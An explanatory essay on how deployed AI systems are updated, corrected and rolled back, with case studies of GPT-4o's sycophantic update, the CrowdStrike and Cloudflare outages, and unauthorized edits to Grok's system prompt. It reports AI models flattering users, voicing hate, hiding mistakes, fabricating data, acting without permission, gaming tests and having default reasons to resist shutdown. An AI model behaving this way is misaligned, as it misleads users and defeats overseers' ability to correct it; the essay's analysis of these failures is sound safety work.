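# Updating deployed AI: the ability to correct it and the risks of the update channel

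## How deployed AI is changed after release, and why that is a risk

A deployed AI system is one that people outside its developer's laboratory use, such as a chatbot, a programming assistant, or a model inside a hospital's record software. After release, developers continue to train the model, rewrite its instructions, tighten or loosen its safety filters, and ship new versions of the app around it. An update channel is any route by which a change reaches a system in use. The system's correctability is the ability this channel gives someone to repair, restrict or withdraw it. The channel also creates exposure, which is the harm that an attacker, or the developer by accident, can send through it.

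For decades, developers have been able to correct ordinary software after release, and the update channel has carried risks. AI systems are more complicated because several separate parts can each change how the product behaves, and an outsider usually cannot tell which of them did.

### The parts of a deployed system

A chatbot is made up of several parts, though people speak of it as a single thing, "the model". *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts these parts into a model layer, a system layer and a surface layer.

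The model layer consists of the weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. To change them, someone who has the file must train the model further or replace it with another. This takes longer than changing the other parts. A new base model takes months, though a round of extra training takes less.

The system prompt is much easier to change. It is a set of instructions, in ordinary language, that the operator places before every conversation, and an employee with the right access can edit it without retraining the model. On April 16, 2026, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt of its programming assistant, Claude Code, that limited the text between the model's actions to 25 words and its final answers to 100, unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested the line internally for weeks and found no harm. Broader tests then showed a 3 percent drop on one evaluation,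 and the company removed the line on April 20, according to its report *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*.

Safety filters, or classifiers, are smaller AI models that check what users ask and what the main model answers. When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in 2026, it made the biology filter so broad that almost any biology question triggered it. Staff then spent several weeks rewriting the filter's rules with comments from experts, produced new training data from those rules, and retrained the filter. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut diverted biology requests by about 85 percent in the company's own tests. Fable 5 kept its name, but it had become a noticeably different product for users such as a nurse with a question about lab results.

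When a request trips the filter, routing, the part of the system that decides which model answers, can pass it to the less capable Claude Opus 5 instead of the request being refused. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) shows outside developers how to run this switch either on Anthropic's servers or in their own software. Ordinary users can also turn automatic switching off, as Anthropic's help pages for Opus 5 explain. The filter still runs, but a flagged message then pauses the conversation.

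The last component is the client software, the app or program through which the user reaches the model. It controls how much of the earlier conversation is sent to the model and how long the model may reason before answering. A fault in this software can make the product worse even when the model's weights are unchanged. Claude Code had problems in March and April 2026, for example, but programmers who called the same Claude models directly were not affected.

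### Where the copies run

Who can change these parts depends largely on whose computers hold them. Most people use models that the maker runs on its own machines and offers through a website or an API (application programming interface), which lets other software call the model. The maker can then change any part for everyone, and can cut off one customer or all of them. Users cannot keep the old version when the maker replaces it. OpenAI set a retirement date for GPT-5.6, a popular chat model, in November 2026, although some of its users thought the replacement was worse, as Blake reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* (2026).

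In another arrangement, a customer keeps a copy of the weights on its own network and decides when to install changes. If that network has no outside connection, the maker may be unable to see or repair the copy. Cloud companies that host other firms' models fall in between. Abraham and Bucknall recorded that Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on April 20, 2026, but Amazon's cloud listed the model until September 10, 143 days later.

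A developer can also publish a model's weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Such an open-weight model has no update channel in the usual sense, because the developer can release a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it or delete the old one. The same is true of stolen copies of a private model.

### Deployment corrections

*Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) explains why a developer might want to change a model after release even if it tested the model properly beforehand. Later work has built on that explanation, and the paper's title gave such changes their name. The three researchers, then at a think tank called the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, borrowed much of their scheme from the way cybersecurity teams respond to break-ins.

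O'Brien and colleagues argue that testing before release can't catch every danger. Testing tools are immature, and nobody can try every use of a general-purpose model. Some failures appear only when the model interacts with other systems or faces determined attackers, and some harms take a long time to build. A deceptive model might recognize a test and behave well until it was over. A model that was safe at release may also not stay safe, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of existing models, for instance by connecting them to tools. O'Brien and colleagues say the developer's own incremental updates can also create new dangers if nobody assesses them before they ship.

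The responses they list run from mild to drastic:

- restricting users, by blocking particular people or by serving only an approved list;
- limiting how often anyone can use the model, for example by capping requests per hour;
- limiting capabilities, by filtering outputs, shortening the text the model can take in at once, or retraining it;
- forbidding certain uses, such as those where a failure could cost lives;
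- shutting the model down, which may mean withdrawing it from the market, cutting the power, or destroying the files.

In one of their invented scenarios, the same setting creates a danger and is then used to correct it. A company raises the hourly limit on requests to a model that has long been in safe use. The higher limit makes self-directing AI agents practical, and before long somebody uses them to destabilize a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except customers it had approved in advance, such as emergency services, and lifts that limit again some months later.

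These measures work only if the developer controls access to the model. O'Brien and colleagues state that the restrictions are largely unenforceable for open models. They advise developers to keep control of access and to require partners who hold the weights to carry out any correction the developer orders. They see cloud companies as one partial remedy for copies the developer can't reach, because most large deployments run on those companies' computers and a cloud company can cut off a customer no matter who made the model.

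The harder difficulty, to my mind the one that matters most in practice, is dependence.

Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days. Hardly anything relied on either by then. Once hospitals and power companies have built a model into their work, withdrawing it may cause serious harm, and the developer risks losing customers to a less careful rival. O'Brien and colleagues therefore want fallback plans written into contracts. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that shutdowns and changes to a model conflict with the stability that users need, and that researchers cannot repeat an experiment on a model that has since changed. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes a design rule that a deployment must never create dependencies that prevent a safe rollback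 or an emergency shutdown.

Other work has moved the list toward standards and law. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) treats corrections as one layer in a defense that assumes any single layer may fail. The European Union's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, commits its signatories to restrict, withdraw or recall a model as necessary if its risks become unacceptable. Under the Code's text, which appears on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, a developer must also finish a full new risk assessment before releasing any deliberate change that materially undermines its case that the model is safe. The Code's examples of such changes include further training and access to new tools. It is much less clear whether a one-line edit to a system prompt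 would ever qualify.

In practice, AI companies are only partly prepared to deal with problems after release. *Beyond Training* (2026) looked for documented procedures to slow down access, suspend a customer, retire a version and close a whole platform, and found four vendors that offer them in part. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google DeepMind 10 percent for its handling of new risks discovered after deployment, because the company had no formal process for adding them to its risk models. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes incident response across the field as fragmented and sometimes improvised. Companies have revoked or restricted access to models before, but in comparatively minor incidents, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), so those cases are little guide to how well this would work in a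 serious one.

### What else the channel can carry

An update channel that can quickly fix every deployed copy of an AI can also spread a harmful change to all of them just as quickly. Closing the channel removes that danger, but then known faults, and any found later, cannot be fixed. Harm can come through an open channel in four ways.

An outside attacker can take over the update channel. In the SolarWinds attack, which O'Brien and colleagues cite, intruders hijacked the update process for a piece of logging software and used it to send malicious code to thousands of users. Customers had little reason to suspect the code, since it arrived the same way as their usual fixes.

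Employees who maintain a system prompt or a filter have legitimate access to it, and one of them may use that access for a purpose the company never approved. The EU Code requires developers to plan for insider threats, but the security commitment in the Future of Life Institute's copy concerns theft, unauthorized access and unauthorized release. An unapproved edit by an employee with legitimate access does not fit well into any of these categories.

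An update can do harm by accident. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic shipped a change to Claude Code that was meant to save users money. If a session had been idle for over an hour, the software was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once. Because of a bug, it cleared the reasoning again at every later turn, so the model kept working while losing track of why it had chosen its actions. The change had passed human and automated code review, several kinds of automated test, and use by the company's own staff. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. It released a fix on April 10, fifteen days after the original change.

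An update can also be silent, meaning that it affects behavior but the provider does not publicly tie it to a named version and date. The change may be an improvement, but it does harm when people keep relying on what they knew about the earlier version. A hospital that tested an assistant in March and still relies on the results in June may be using a system it never tested. One update can fit several of these descriptions, as when a mistake goes out unannounced.

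### Ways to make a channel safer

Developers and users have some ways to keep an update channel open while limiting the harm from a bad change. In a staged rollout, the developer releases a change to a small share of users first and widens the release only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose a provider can reach a million copies within an hour, and a bad change takes a day to notice. If the provider updates every copy at once, a million copies run the bad change for about a day. If it updates one copy in a hundred and waits, ten thousand do. But when the change is a repair, the same wait leaves 990,000 copies with the old fault for another day. Waiting makes sense when the likely damage from a bad change outweighs the damage the fault is already doing, so a provider may reasonably decide not to wait in an emergency. A small first stage may also miss a bug that appears only under rare conditions.

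Rollback means returning a system to an earlier version, which takes more than restoring the old prompt. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) lists the earlier configuration, the versions of connected tools, the routing state and sometimes the system's stored memory among the things a developer may have to restore. Rollback cannot undo some effects, such as an email the faulty version has already sent.

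A recall withdraws or repairs copies that the maker has already distributed, so it depends on someone being able to find them. A digital signature is a cryptographic mark showing that the holder of a particular key approved a file and that nobody has altered it since. Providers often offer a model both under an alias, a name they can point to different versions over time, and as snapshots, which are fixed versions with their own identifiers. Version pinning is a user's choice to keep calling one snapshot, which keeps its old faults, for as long as the provider serves it.

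### Three questions to ask of any deployment

The technical details vary a great deal between systems, but most of what matters is who can send a change, who can refuse or undo it, and who can see that it happened. These need not be the same people. O'Brien and colleagues point to the cord on Toyota's production line that lets any worker call a halt. A company could likewise let many people stop a change while allowing very few to send one.

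Another episode from Claude Code shows why it helps to ask the questions separately. On March 4, 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium because long waits had made the program look frozen. Only Anthropic could send that change, but a message in the program explained it, and any user could reverse it for their own sessions with a short command. Anthropic also sent the change that introduced the memory bug three weeks later, but users saw only that the assistant had become forgetful, and they could hardly refuse a change they did not know about. Even the visible change caused trouble for 34 days. Users complained that the assistant seemed less intelligent, and Anthropic added more notices about the setting, but most users kept the new default until Anthropic restored the old one on April 7.

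## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: a staged rollout and a rollback

A year before the trouble with Claude Code, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT and had to withdraw it within days. The update made GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them whether or not they were right. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. When one user described a joke business plan, ChatGPT called it genius and suggested investing $30,000. When another pretended to have paranoid delusions, ChatGPT praised the user's clear thinking. VentureBeat (2025) reported both examples, along with complaints from well-known people in the industry.

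OpenAI had tried the update on a small group of users before releasing it to everyone, roughly as advocates of staged rollout recommend, and those users liked it.

### The checks before release

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's longer account, describes how the company makes such updates. Staff test many small changes to training separately, then combine them into one model. Much of the training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Some signals reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. The weight given to each signal shapes the model's behavior.

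The combined model then went through four kinds of check. In offline evaluations, staff ran it on fixed sets of questions about math, coding, conversation and personality. Experienced employees also spent time talking to it, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and invented facts, but used those results mainly to track progress. The last check was an A/B test, in which a small number of users got the new model and OpenAI compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of people on the old one.

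The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also thought the new signal probably made the sycophancy worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

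The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. In hands-on testing, some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, none of them explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style.

Employees gave reporters an account that reflects worse on OpenAI. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former staff. It reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version, known internally as HH, too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. The team set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If that is right, the company overruled a fairly specific warning, which is harder to excuse than overruling a vague unease. In both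 accounts, managers chose good metrics over the judgment of their own experts. OpenAI has since called that the wrong decision.

### Undoing it on OpenAI's own servers

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and reached everyone on Friday. Staff watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday, April 27, they could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began a full rollback to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid adding new faults.

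OpenAI runs ChatGPT's model on servers it controls, so it can roll back an update by loading the earlier weights and directing users' messages to them. Users install nothing, and someone who closed the app on Sunday could find the old model there on Wednesday without knowing it had changed. Changing the system prompt was quicker, but it is a weaker remedy. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes system prompts as having a more limited effect than further training, and Joanne Jang, then head of model behavior at OpenAI, called them too blunt for nuanced behavior, as VentureBeat reported. The prompt change made sense as a stopgap during the slower rollback.

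A rollback brings back any faults in the version it restores. In ordinary software, these may include security holes, which is why an attacker may want to force a rollback. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored, a late-March model called GG, was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, although the company said its responses were more balanced. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had himself complained that "the last couple of" updates were too flattering. Going back further would have meant losing GG's gains in math, science and coding, so OpenAI kept it and adjusted its system prompt. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) doubted that small fixes would fully cure sycophancy without larger changes to how companies train models.

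The rollback also could not undo conversations that had already taken place. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who were hospitalized and three who died. An update that was in use for only a few days cannot account for all of those cases, so going back one version may not have been enough.

### What OpenAI promised, and what it has done

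In its account of May 2, 2025, OpenAI said that it would:

- treat problems of behavior, such as deception, invented facts and a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good;
- in some cases, let volunteers try an "alpha" version before launch;
- give more weight to hands-on testing by staff;
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests;
- test more thoroughly whether models follow its Model Spec, the public description of how they should behave;
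- announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI has made the most progress on measurement. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, where a lower score is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main model scored 0.052. In April, OpenAI had used an A/B test to find out whether people liked the model. During early A/B tests of GPT-5, it also checked a random sample of answers for sycophancy, which was 69 percent less common than with GPT-4o in answers to free users and 75 percent less common in answers to paying users.

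Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the nonprofit Common Sense Media, also found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation. In October 2025 OpenAI published evaluations comparing the August 15 and October 3 versions of ChatGPT's default model, including a new test for emotional reliance. The evaluations gave outsiders dates and figures for a change within GPT-5, which they had not had for the April update to GPT-4o.

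The best evidence that behavior can now stop a launch came more than a year later, when OpenAI cancelled the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Citing a Wall Street Journal report, Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, writes that OpenAI did so because the model had become less honest about what it had done and more prone to pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission. Deception was on the 2025 list of blocking concerns, so OpenAI appears to have kept its promise, although for a new model and not for a routine update like the one that went wrong. OpenAI has also become more open about failures after release. In September 2026 it disclosed six cases of models hiding mistakes or making up data and set out how it would report such incidents in future, according to Constantin (2026), in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six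 new model incidents*.

The commercial pressure behind the April decision persisted. HH had done well in testing partly because users were more likely to come back to it each day. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of raising daily active users by 5 percent before the end of the year.

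### Why the small test missed the fault

A staged rollout typically begins with the company's own employees, then expands to perhaps one percent of users, then ten percent, and so on. At each stage, the company compares the new version with the old one. It has to decide how large each stage should be, how long to wait before the next, and what counts as a problem.

The size of a stage matters most when a fault is rare. Suppose a fault appears in a fraction p of conversations, and each conversation is independent of the others. The chance that a single conversation does not show it is 1 − p, and the chance that n conversations in a row do not show it is (1 − p)^n. So the chance of the fault appearing at least once is

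1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a fault affects one conversation in 1,000, a test of 100 conversations has about a 10 percent chance of including it. The chance rises to 63 percent with 1,000 conversations and 95 percent with 3,000. To be fairly sure of seeing a fault at least once, a company therefore needs to test about three times as many conversations as it takes, on average, for the fault to occur once.

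GPT-4o's flattery was probably common enough to show up in testing. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the new version flattered people badly in 5 percent of conversations. Someone who read 100 of them would have a more than 99 percent chance of seeing it, and an A/B test with 100,000 conversations would contain about 5,000 examples. But seeing the flattery helps only if someone is looking for that fault, and OpenAI was counting signs of approval.

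Suppose that users press thumbs-up in 4 percent of ordinary conversations and 8 percent of flattering ones. In 100,000 conversations, the old version never flatters and collects 4,000 thumbs-up. The new version flatters in 5,000 conversations and collects 400 thumbs-up from those and 3,800 from the other 95,000, for a total of 4,200. The fault has raised the score by 5 percent. A larger test would not help, because users do prefer the new version and more data would only make the company more certain of that.

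The formula can account for this by replacing p with p × d, where d is the fraction of conversations containing the fault in which an observer recognizes it. When d is zero, the chance of detection is zero however large n is. OpenAI's expert testers saw far fewer conversations than an A/B test produces, but they could recognize something odd. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's account, the independent developer Willison (2025) considered it the company's biggest mistake to follow the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers' judgment.

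Short tests can also miss harm that develops over weeks of use, a weakness the formula leaves out. OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It had already worked with MIT researchers to follow 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely or unhappy people may use a chatbot more, so this does not show that heavy use caused the harm. But it gave OpenAI some reason to doubt that an update is good for people just because they come back every day.

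OpenAI might have limited the damage anyway by widening the release more slowly. It went from a small test to all users in about a day and did its monitoring afterwards. If it had stopped at a tenth of its users for the weekend, some 50 million people would have had the new version, surely enough to produce plenty of complaints, and the other 450 million would have kept the old one. This would have worked because the flattery was crude enough for users to notice. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, argued at the time that people were talking about GPT-4o only because it was bad at being a sycophant. If the flattery had been subtler, both the ratings and the complaints might have revealed little.

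### CrowdStrike and the machines that needed repair by hand

Willison compared OpenAI's account to a good postmortem of a service outage. The security company CrowdStrike had published one the year before, after its update crashed millions of computers. The fault was impossible to overlook, so CrowdStrike would almost certainly have caught it by releasing the update to even a few computers first.

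CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that runs on customers' computers and watches for attacks. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New versions of the sensor go to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. Rapid Response Content consists of patterns of activity for the sensor to look for. In July 2024, CrowdStrike tested this content less thoroughly than new sensor versions and did not release it in stages, and even customers who had chosen to stay on an older sensor received it.

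The content released on July 19, 2024, exposed a mismatch that had existed since February. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that one type of pattern had 21 fields, while the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Nobody had noticed because every earlier pattern had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the last field, so the sensor never needed the missing value. When one of the new patterns required a 21st value, the sensor tried to read it from invalid memory and crashed. Windows crashed too, because part of the sensor runs in the operating system's core. CrowdStrike's automated validator had approved the pattern on the assumption that all 21 values would be there. The company was also more confident because earlier patterns of the same type had worked without trouble.

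p was close to 1 for an affected machine, so ten ordinary Windows computers running a recent sensor would have been a large enough first stage.

CrowdStrike released the content at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. CrowdStrike acted much faster than OpenAI, but the withdrawal protected only computers that had not yet received the file. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected about 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than one percent of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organizations that run critical services, such as airlines.

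CrowdStrike withdrew the bad file in little more than an hour, but it could not fix most of these computers by sending a corrected one. Its driver loads early in startup, so a machine that had the bad file tended to crash again before it could download a good one. The remedy, according to GeekWire, was to start the machine in safe mode, which loads only the essentials, and delete the file. Someone had to do this on each computer. Microsoft sent hundreds of engineers to help customers and released a recovery tool that ran from a USB drive, though SecurityWeek noted that preparing the drive required administrative privileges. About 99 percent of the sensors were back online by July 29, ten days after the faulty release.

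OpenAI could reverse its update from machines that still worked and were under its control, whereas CrowdStrike had to reach other people's computers through the software that was crashing them. An AI model installed on a phone or a hospital's own server is closer to CrowdStrike's case. The maker can send another update if the first one leaves the device running and connected. Otherwise, the maker needs the owner's help, unless it has already given the device a way to recover by itself.

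CrowdStrike has since added the missing stages. New content goes first to a small test group, called a canary, and then to successively larger groups, with a waiting period after each step. Customers can also choose when and where to install it.

### Fixes that cannot wait

But staging also slows down urgent repairs. CrowdStrike had a reason to send its content quickly, since attackers do not wait while a security company tests its defenses. An AI company that has just found a way around its model's safety filter has the same reason to release a fix quickly.

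An outage at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, shows both the force and the limits of this objection. On December 5, 2025, Cloudflare was gradually releasing a change to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites (Cloudflare, 2025). During the rollout, staff noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the change, so they switched the tool off through a different system that reaches the whole network within seconds. That step triggered an old bug. Websites accounting for about 28 percent of the web traffic that Cloudflare serves returned errors for about 25 minutes, until staff reversed that step.

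Cloudflare released the urgent fix in stages. The change that caused the outage did not need to be instant, but it went out instantly because the fast system was available. That change also relied on an emergency "killswitch" for disabling rules, which staff had used many times before but never on a rule of this type.

Less than three weeks earlier, an automatic update to a bot-detection classifier had caused a longer outage on the same network. Cloudflare concluded in its follow-up plan, *Code Orange* (2025), that near-instant deployment is often useful but "rarely necessary". It decided to release changes to settings the way it already released new software, first to employees and then to growing shares of customers, starting with those on free plans. If the figures at any stage look wrong, the system reverses the change automatically. By May 2026, Cloudflare had built a system to do this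 for settings by default.

*Safe Software Deployment* (2024), a joint guide from CISA, the FBI and Australia's ACSC, gives similar advice. Both code and settings should pass through defined phases, according to the Australian Cyber Security Centre's (2024) summary. The guide allows urgent security patches to move faster, but DataGuidance reports that companies should still keep an "emergency stop" in case the patch itself goes wrong. A company can shorten the wait at each stage without dropping the stages. A few minutes on a few machines would have been enough to catch a fault as obvious as CrowdStrike's, but would have done very little to catch one like GPT-4o's. OpenAI was in no such hurry, however, because its update was meant to improve personality and helpfulness and was not an emergency repair.

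Operators also keep a separate route for emergencies. Cloudflare's version, called "break glass", lets certain employees temporarily give themselves extra access to fix a serious problem. Such a route has to work while other systems are failing. In both of Cloudflare's outages, its own security controls kept staff from tools they needed for the repair. In the November outage, many customers could not log in to change their own settings because the login page depended on another Cloudflare product that had gone down.

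## Grok's system prompt in 2025: changes from inside the company

OpenAI's managers approved the update to GPT-4o, though they later regretted it. About two weeks after they withdrew it, Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, announced that somebody had changed its chatbot, Grok, without approval. Grok answers questions in public on Musk's social network, X.

### May: an edit that nobody had approved

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone edited the system prompt of the Grok account that replies to posts on X. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that Musk has often promoted and the South African government denies. It did so in answers to questions about baseball, video games or the renaming of a streaming service.

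Users were the first to notice a change in Grok's answers. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent Grok a photo from a dog show, asked whether it was true, and got an answer about attacks on white farmers. Chatbots usually vary their answers, but Grok's kept making nearly the same points. Golbeck concluded that someone had written the response in by hand and made a mistake that caused it to appear far more often than intended, according to an Associated Press story in Newsday (2025).

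xAI reversed the edit, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported, but did not say when. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) put the episode at a few hours. The Associated Press also dated the fixes to that Wednesday, so the edit was live for 21 hours at most.

Late on Thursday, the company said that the edit had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes. It did not name the person or describe how they had done it. The phrase "rogue employee" came from one of Grok's replies, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quoted alongside the company's statement.

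xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. It also promised extra checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. It had reason to act, because something similar had happened in February. An employee had then told Grok, without asking anyone, to censor criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder, said that this person "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet".

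### July: retired instructions come back

Over the July 4 weekend, xAI added an instruction to Grok's published prompt not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", as long as they were well substantiated. Musk told users they should notice a difference.

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on Monday, July 7, a separate change went live in the software that prepares Grok's input. According to xAI, the change accidentally restored instructions that the company had retired. By Tuesday, Grok was praising Hitler, calling itself "MechaHitler" and making insinuations about Jewish surnames. *Musk's Grok chatbot at the center of antisemitic scandal* (Burke, 2025) reported that users complained. xAI said that its staff saw the replies that morning, but the change stayed live for 16 hours, until they disabled Grok's account mid-afternoon.

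The staff then removed and restored instructions to see which ones mattered, a method called ablation. They blamed a line that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", along with instructions to match the tone of a post and reply like a human. Grok reads the thread it is replying to, so in a hateful thread these instructions led it to post more hate. xAI deleted the old code, reorganized the system and published the new prompt, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

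NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) had already traced the behavior to a different instruction, the weekend line, which xAI removed on Tuesday. Czopek (2025) also pointed to that line in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* The timing fits xAI's account somewhat better, since the weekend line was already in place on Monday and the flood of antisemitic replies came on Tuesday. But outsiders could not check xAI's account, because the line about not being afraid to offend never appeared in the history of its published prompts, as Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. xAI's staff were updating that collection by hand. If xAI was right about the cause, anyone who relied on the published prompts would have blamed the wrong sentence.

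### What became of the promises

xAI did publish prompts, and for some months it published more than most of its rivals. A week after the July incident it found that its new model, Grok 4, was searching the web for its own surname and finding the MechaHitler jokes. It fixed this by editing the prompt and posted the details on GitHub, as Willison (2025) recorded. In November, Future of Life Institute's *System Prompt Transparency* (2025) credited xAI with regularly releasing full prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta released none for their leading models.

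The published record had gaps, however. The prompts for several Grok personas leaked in August 2025, according to OECD's *Leaked Grok AI Prompts Reveal Risky and Harmful Personas* (2025). xAI apparently added instructions against misuse late that month and published them only afterwards, as *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* notes. The published updates later seem to have stopped. At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the collection, listed the latest change as six months old. It is much more likely that xAI stopped publishing changes to Grok's prompts than that it made none for half a year. xAI did include a system prompt when it released the code of its Grok Build software in July 2026, according to Willison.

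Nobody outside the company can tell whether the extra review exists. Neither the risk framework that xAI (2025) issued in August nor the one that xAI (2026) issued the following June mentions reviewing or publishing prompt changes. The later framework names insider threats, but the measures it lists mostly protect the weights and users' data from theft. Both frameworks count the system prompt among the safeguards that make Grok refuse dangerous requests, so an employee who can edit the prompt unchecked can weaken a safeguard as well as slant an answer.

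The July incident came less than eight weeks after xAI promised constant monitoring. If a team was on duty that night, it let the replies continue until the next afternoon. xAI has since described real-time monitoring and alerts based on public comments on X, without saying whether someone is always available to act on them.

By 2026 xAI's wider record on openness was weak. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gave it an F overall and a D for sharing information, though those grades cover much more than prompts. The index singled out Anthropic for publishing its system prompts. According to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77*, a watchdog group called The Midas Project argued that xAI may have broken California law by releasing Grok 4.5 without a transparency report.

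### Why the prompt is so easy to misuse

An edit to the system prompt takes effect for every user of the product with the next reply, and companies often skip the tests they would run on a retrained model. OpenAI relied on that speed for its first repair of GPT-4o, but the speed is just as useful to an insider. Whoever edited Grok's prompt in May needed only access and a few sentences, whereas an employee trying to change a model's politics by training it would need computing time and data, and colleagues would probably test the result.

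That edit failed because it was clumsy. If it had affected only questions about South Africa, most users would have seen nothing odd, and those who asked would have received a slanted answer that looked like any other. A more careful editor could have slanted answers this way for much longer. Paul Graham, a technology investor, wrote at the time that it would be "really bad if widely used AIs got editorialized on the fly".

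One ordinary safeguard is to require a second person to approve each change before it goes live. This would have stopped the February and May edits, but only if the software blocked unapproved changes, since xAI already had a review process in May and someone bypassed it. It would probably not have stopped the weekend line in July, which the company seems to have wanted. A reviewer of the July 7 change would have seen altered code but might not have realized that it gave the model old instructions again. To catch that, the reviewer would have needed to see the complete prompt as Grok received it, and preferably some of Grok's replies to hostile threads.

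A change log records who changed what and when. It prevents little by itself, although people may hesitate if they know their names will be recorded. In May, a log would have identified the account that made the edit, unless the editor could also alter the log. In July, a log of the complete prompt would have shown the retired lines returning at 11 p.m., so xAI's staff could have started their search with that change the next morning.

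Publishing the prompt lets outsiders check it for problems too, and reporters were quoting the weekend line within days. But when staff copy prompts to a public page by hand, an employee who evades review can also leave that page unchanged. Willison proposed having the software publish each new prompt automatically as it goes live. Even Anthropic's published prompts are incomplete. The Future of Life Institute noted that Anthropic's change log does not apply to the API, and that the published text omits the descriptions of the tools the model can use.

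None of this restrains the company's owner, who can order the second approver to approve a change. When a Rolling Stone writer asked Grok whether the rogue employee was Musk, it replied that Musk "wouldn't need to sneak around like some intern". Grok's guess is not evidence of who made the edit, but its reasoning is sound.

### Whose corrections should a model accept?

Grok followed the May instruction with no way of knowing who had written it. Researchers have usually worried about the opposite problem, a model that refuses correction. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) called an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. A rational agent has reasons by default to resist, because it will usually achieve less of its goal if it is switched off or given a different one. They wanted a corrigible system to tolerate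 or assist its programmers' attempts to change it or shut it down, and never to deceive or manipulate them. It should also repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and preserve the programmers' control over any new systems it builds.

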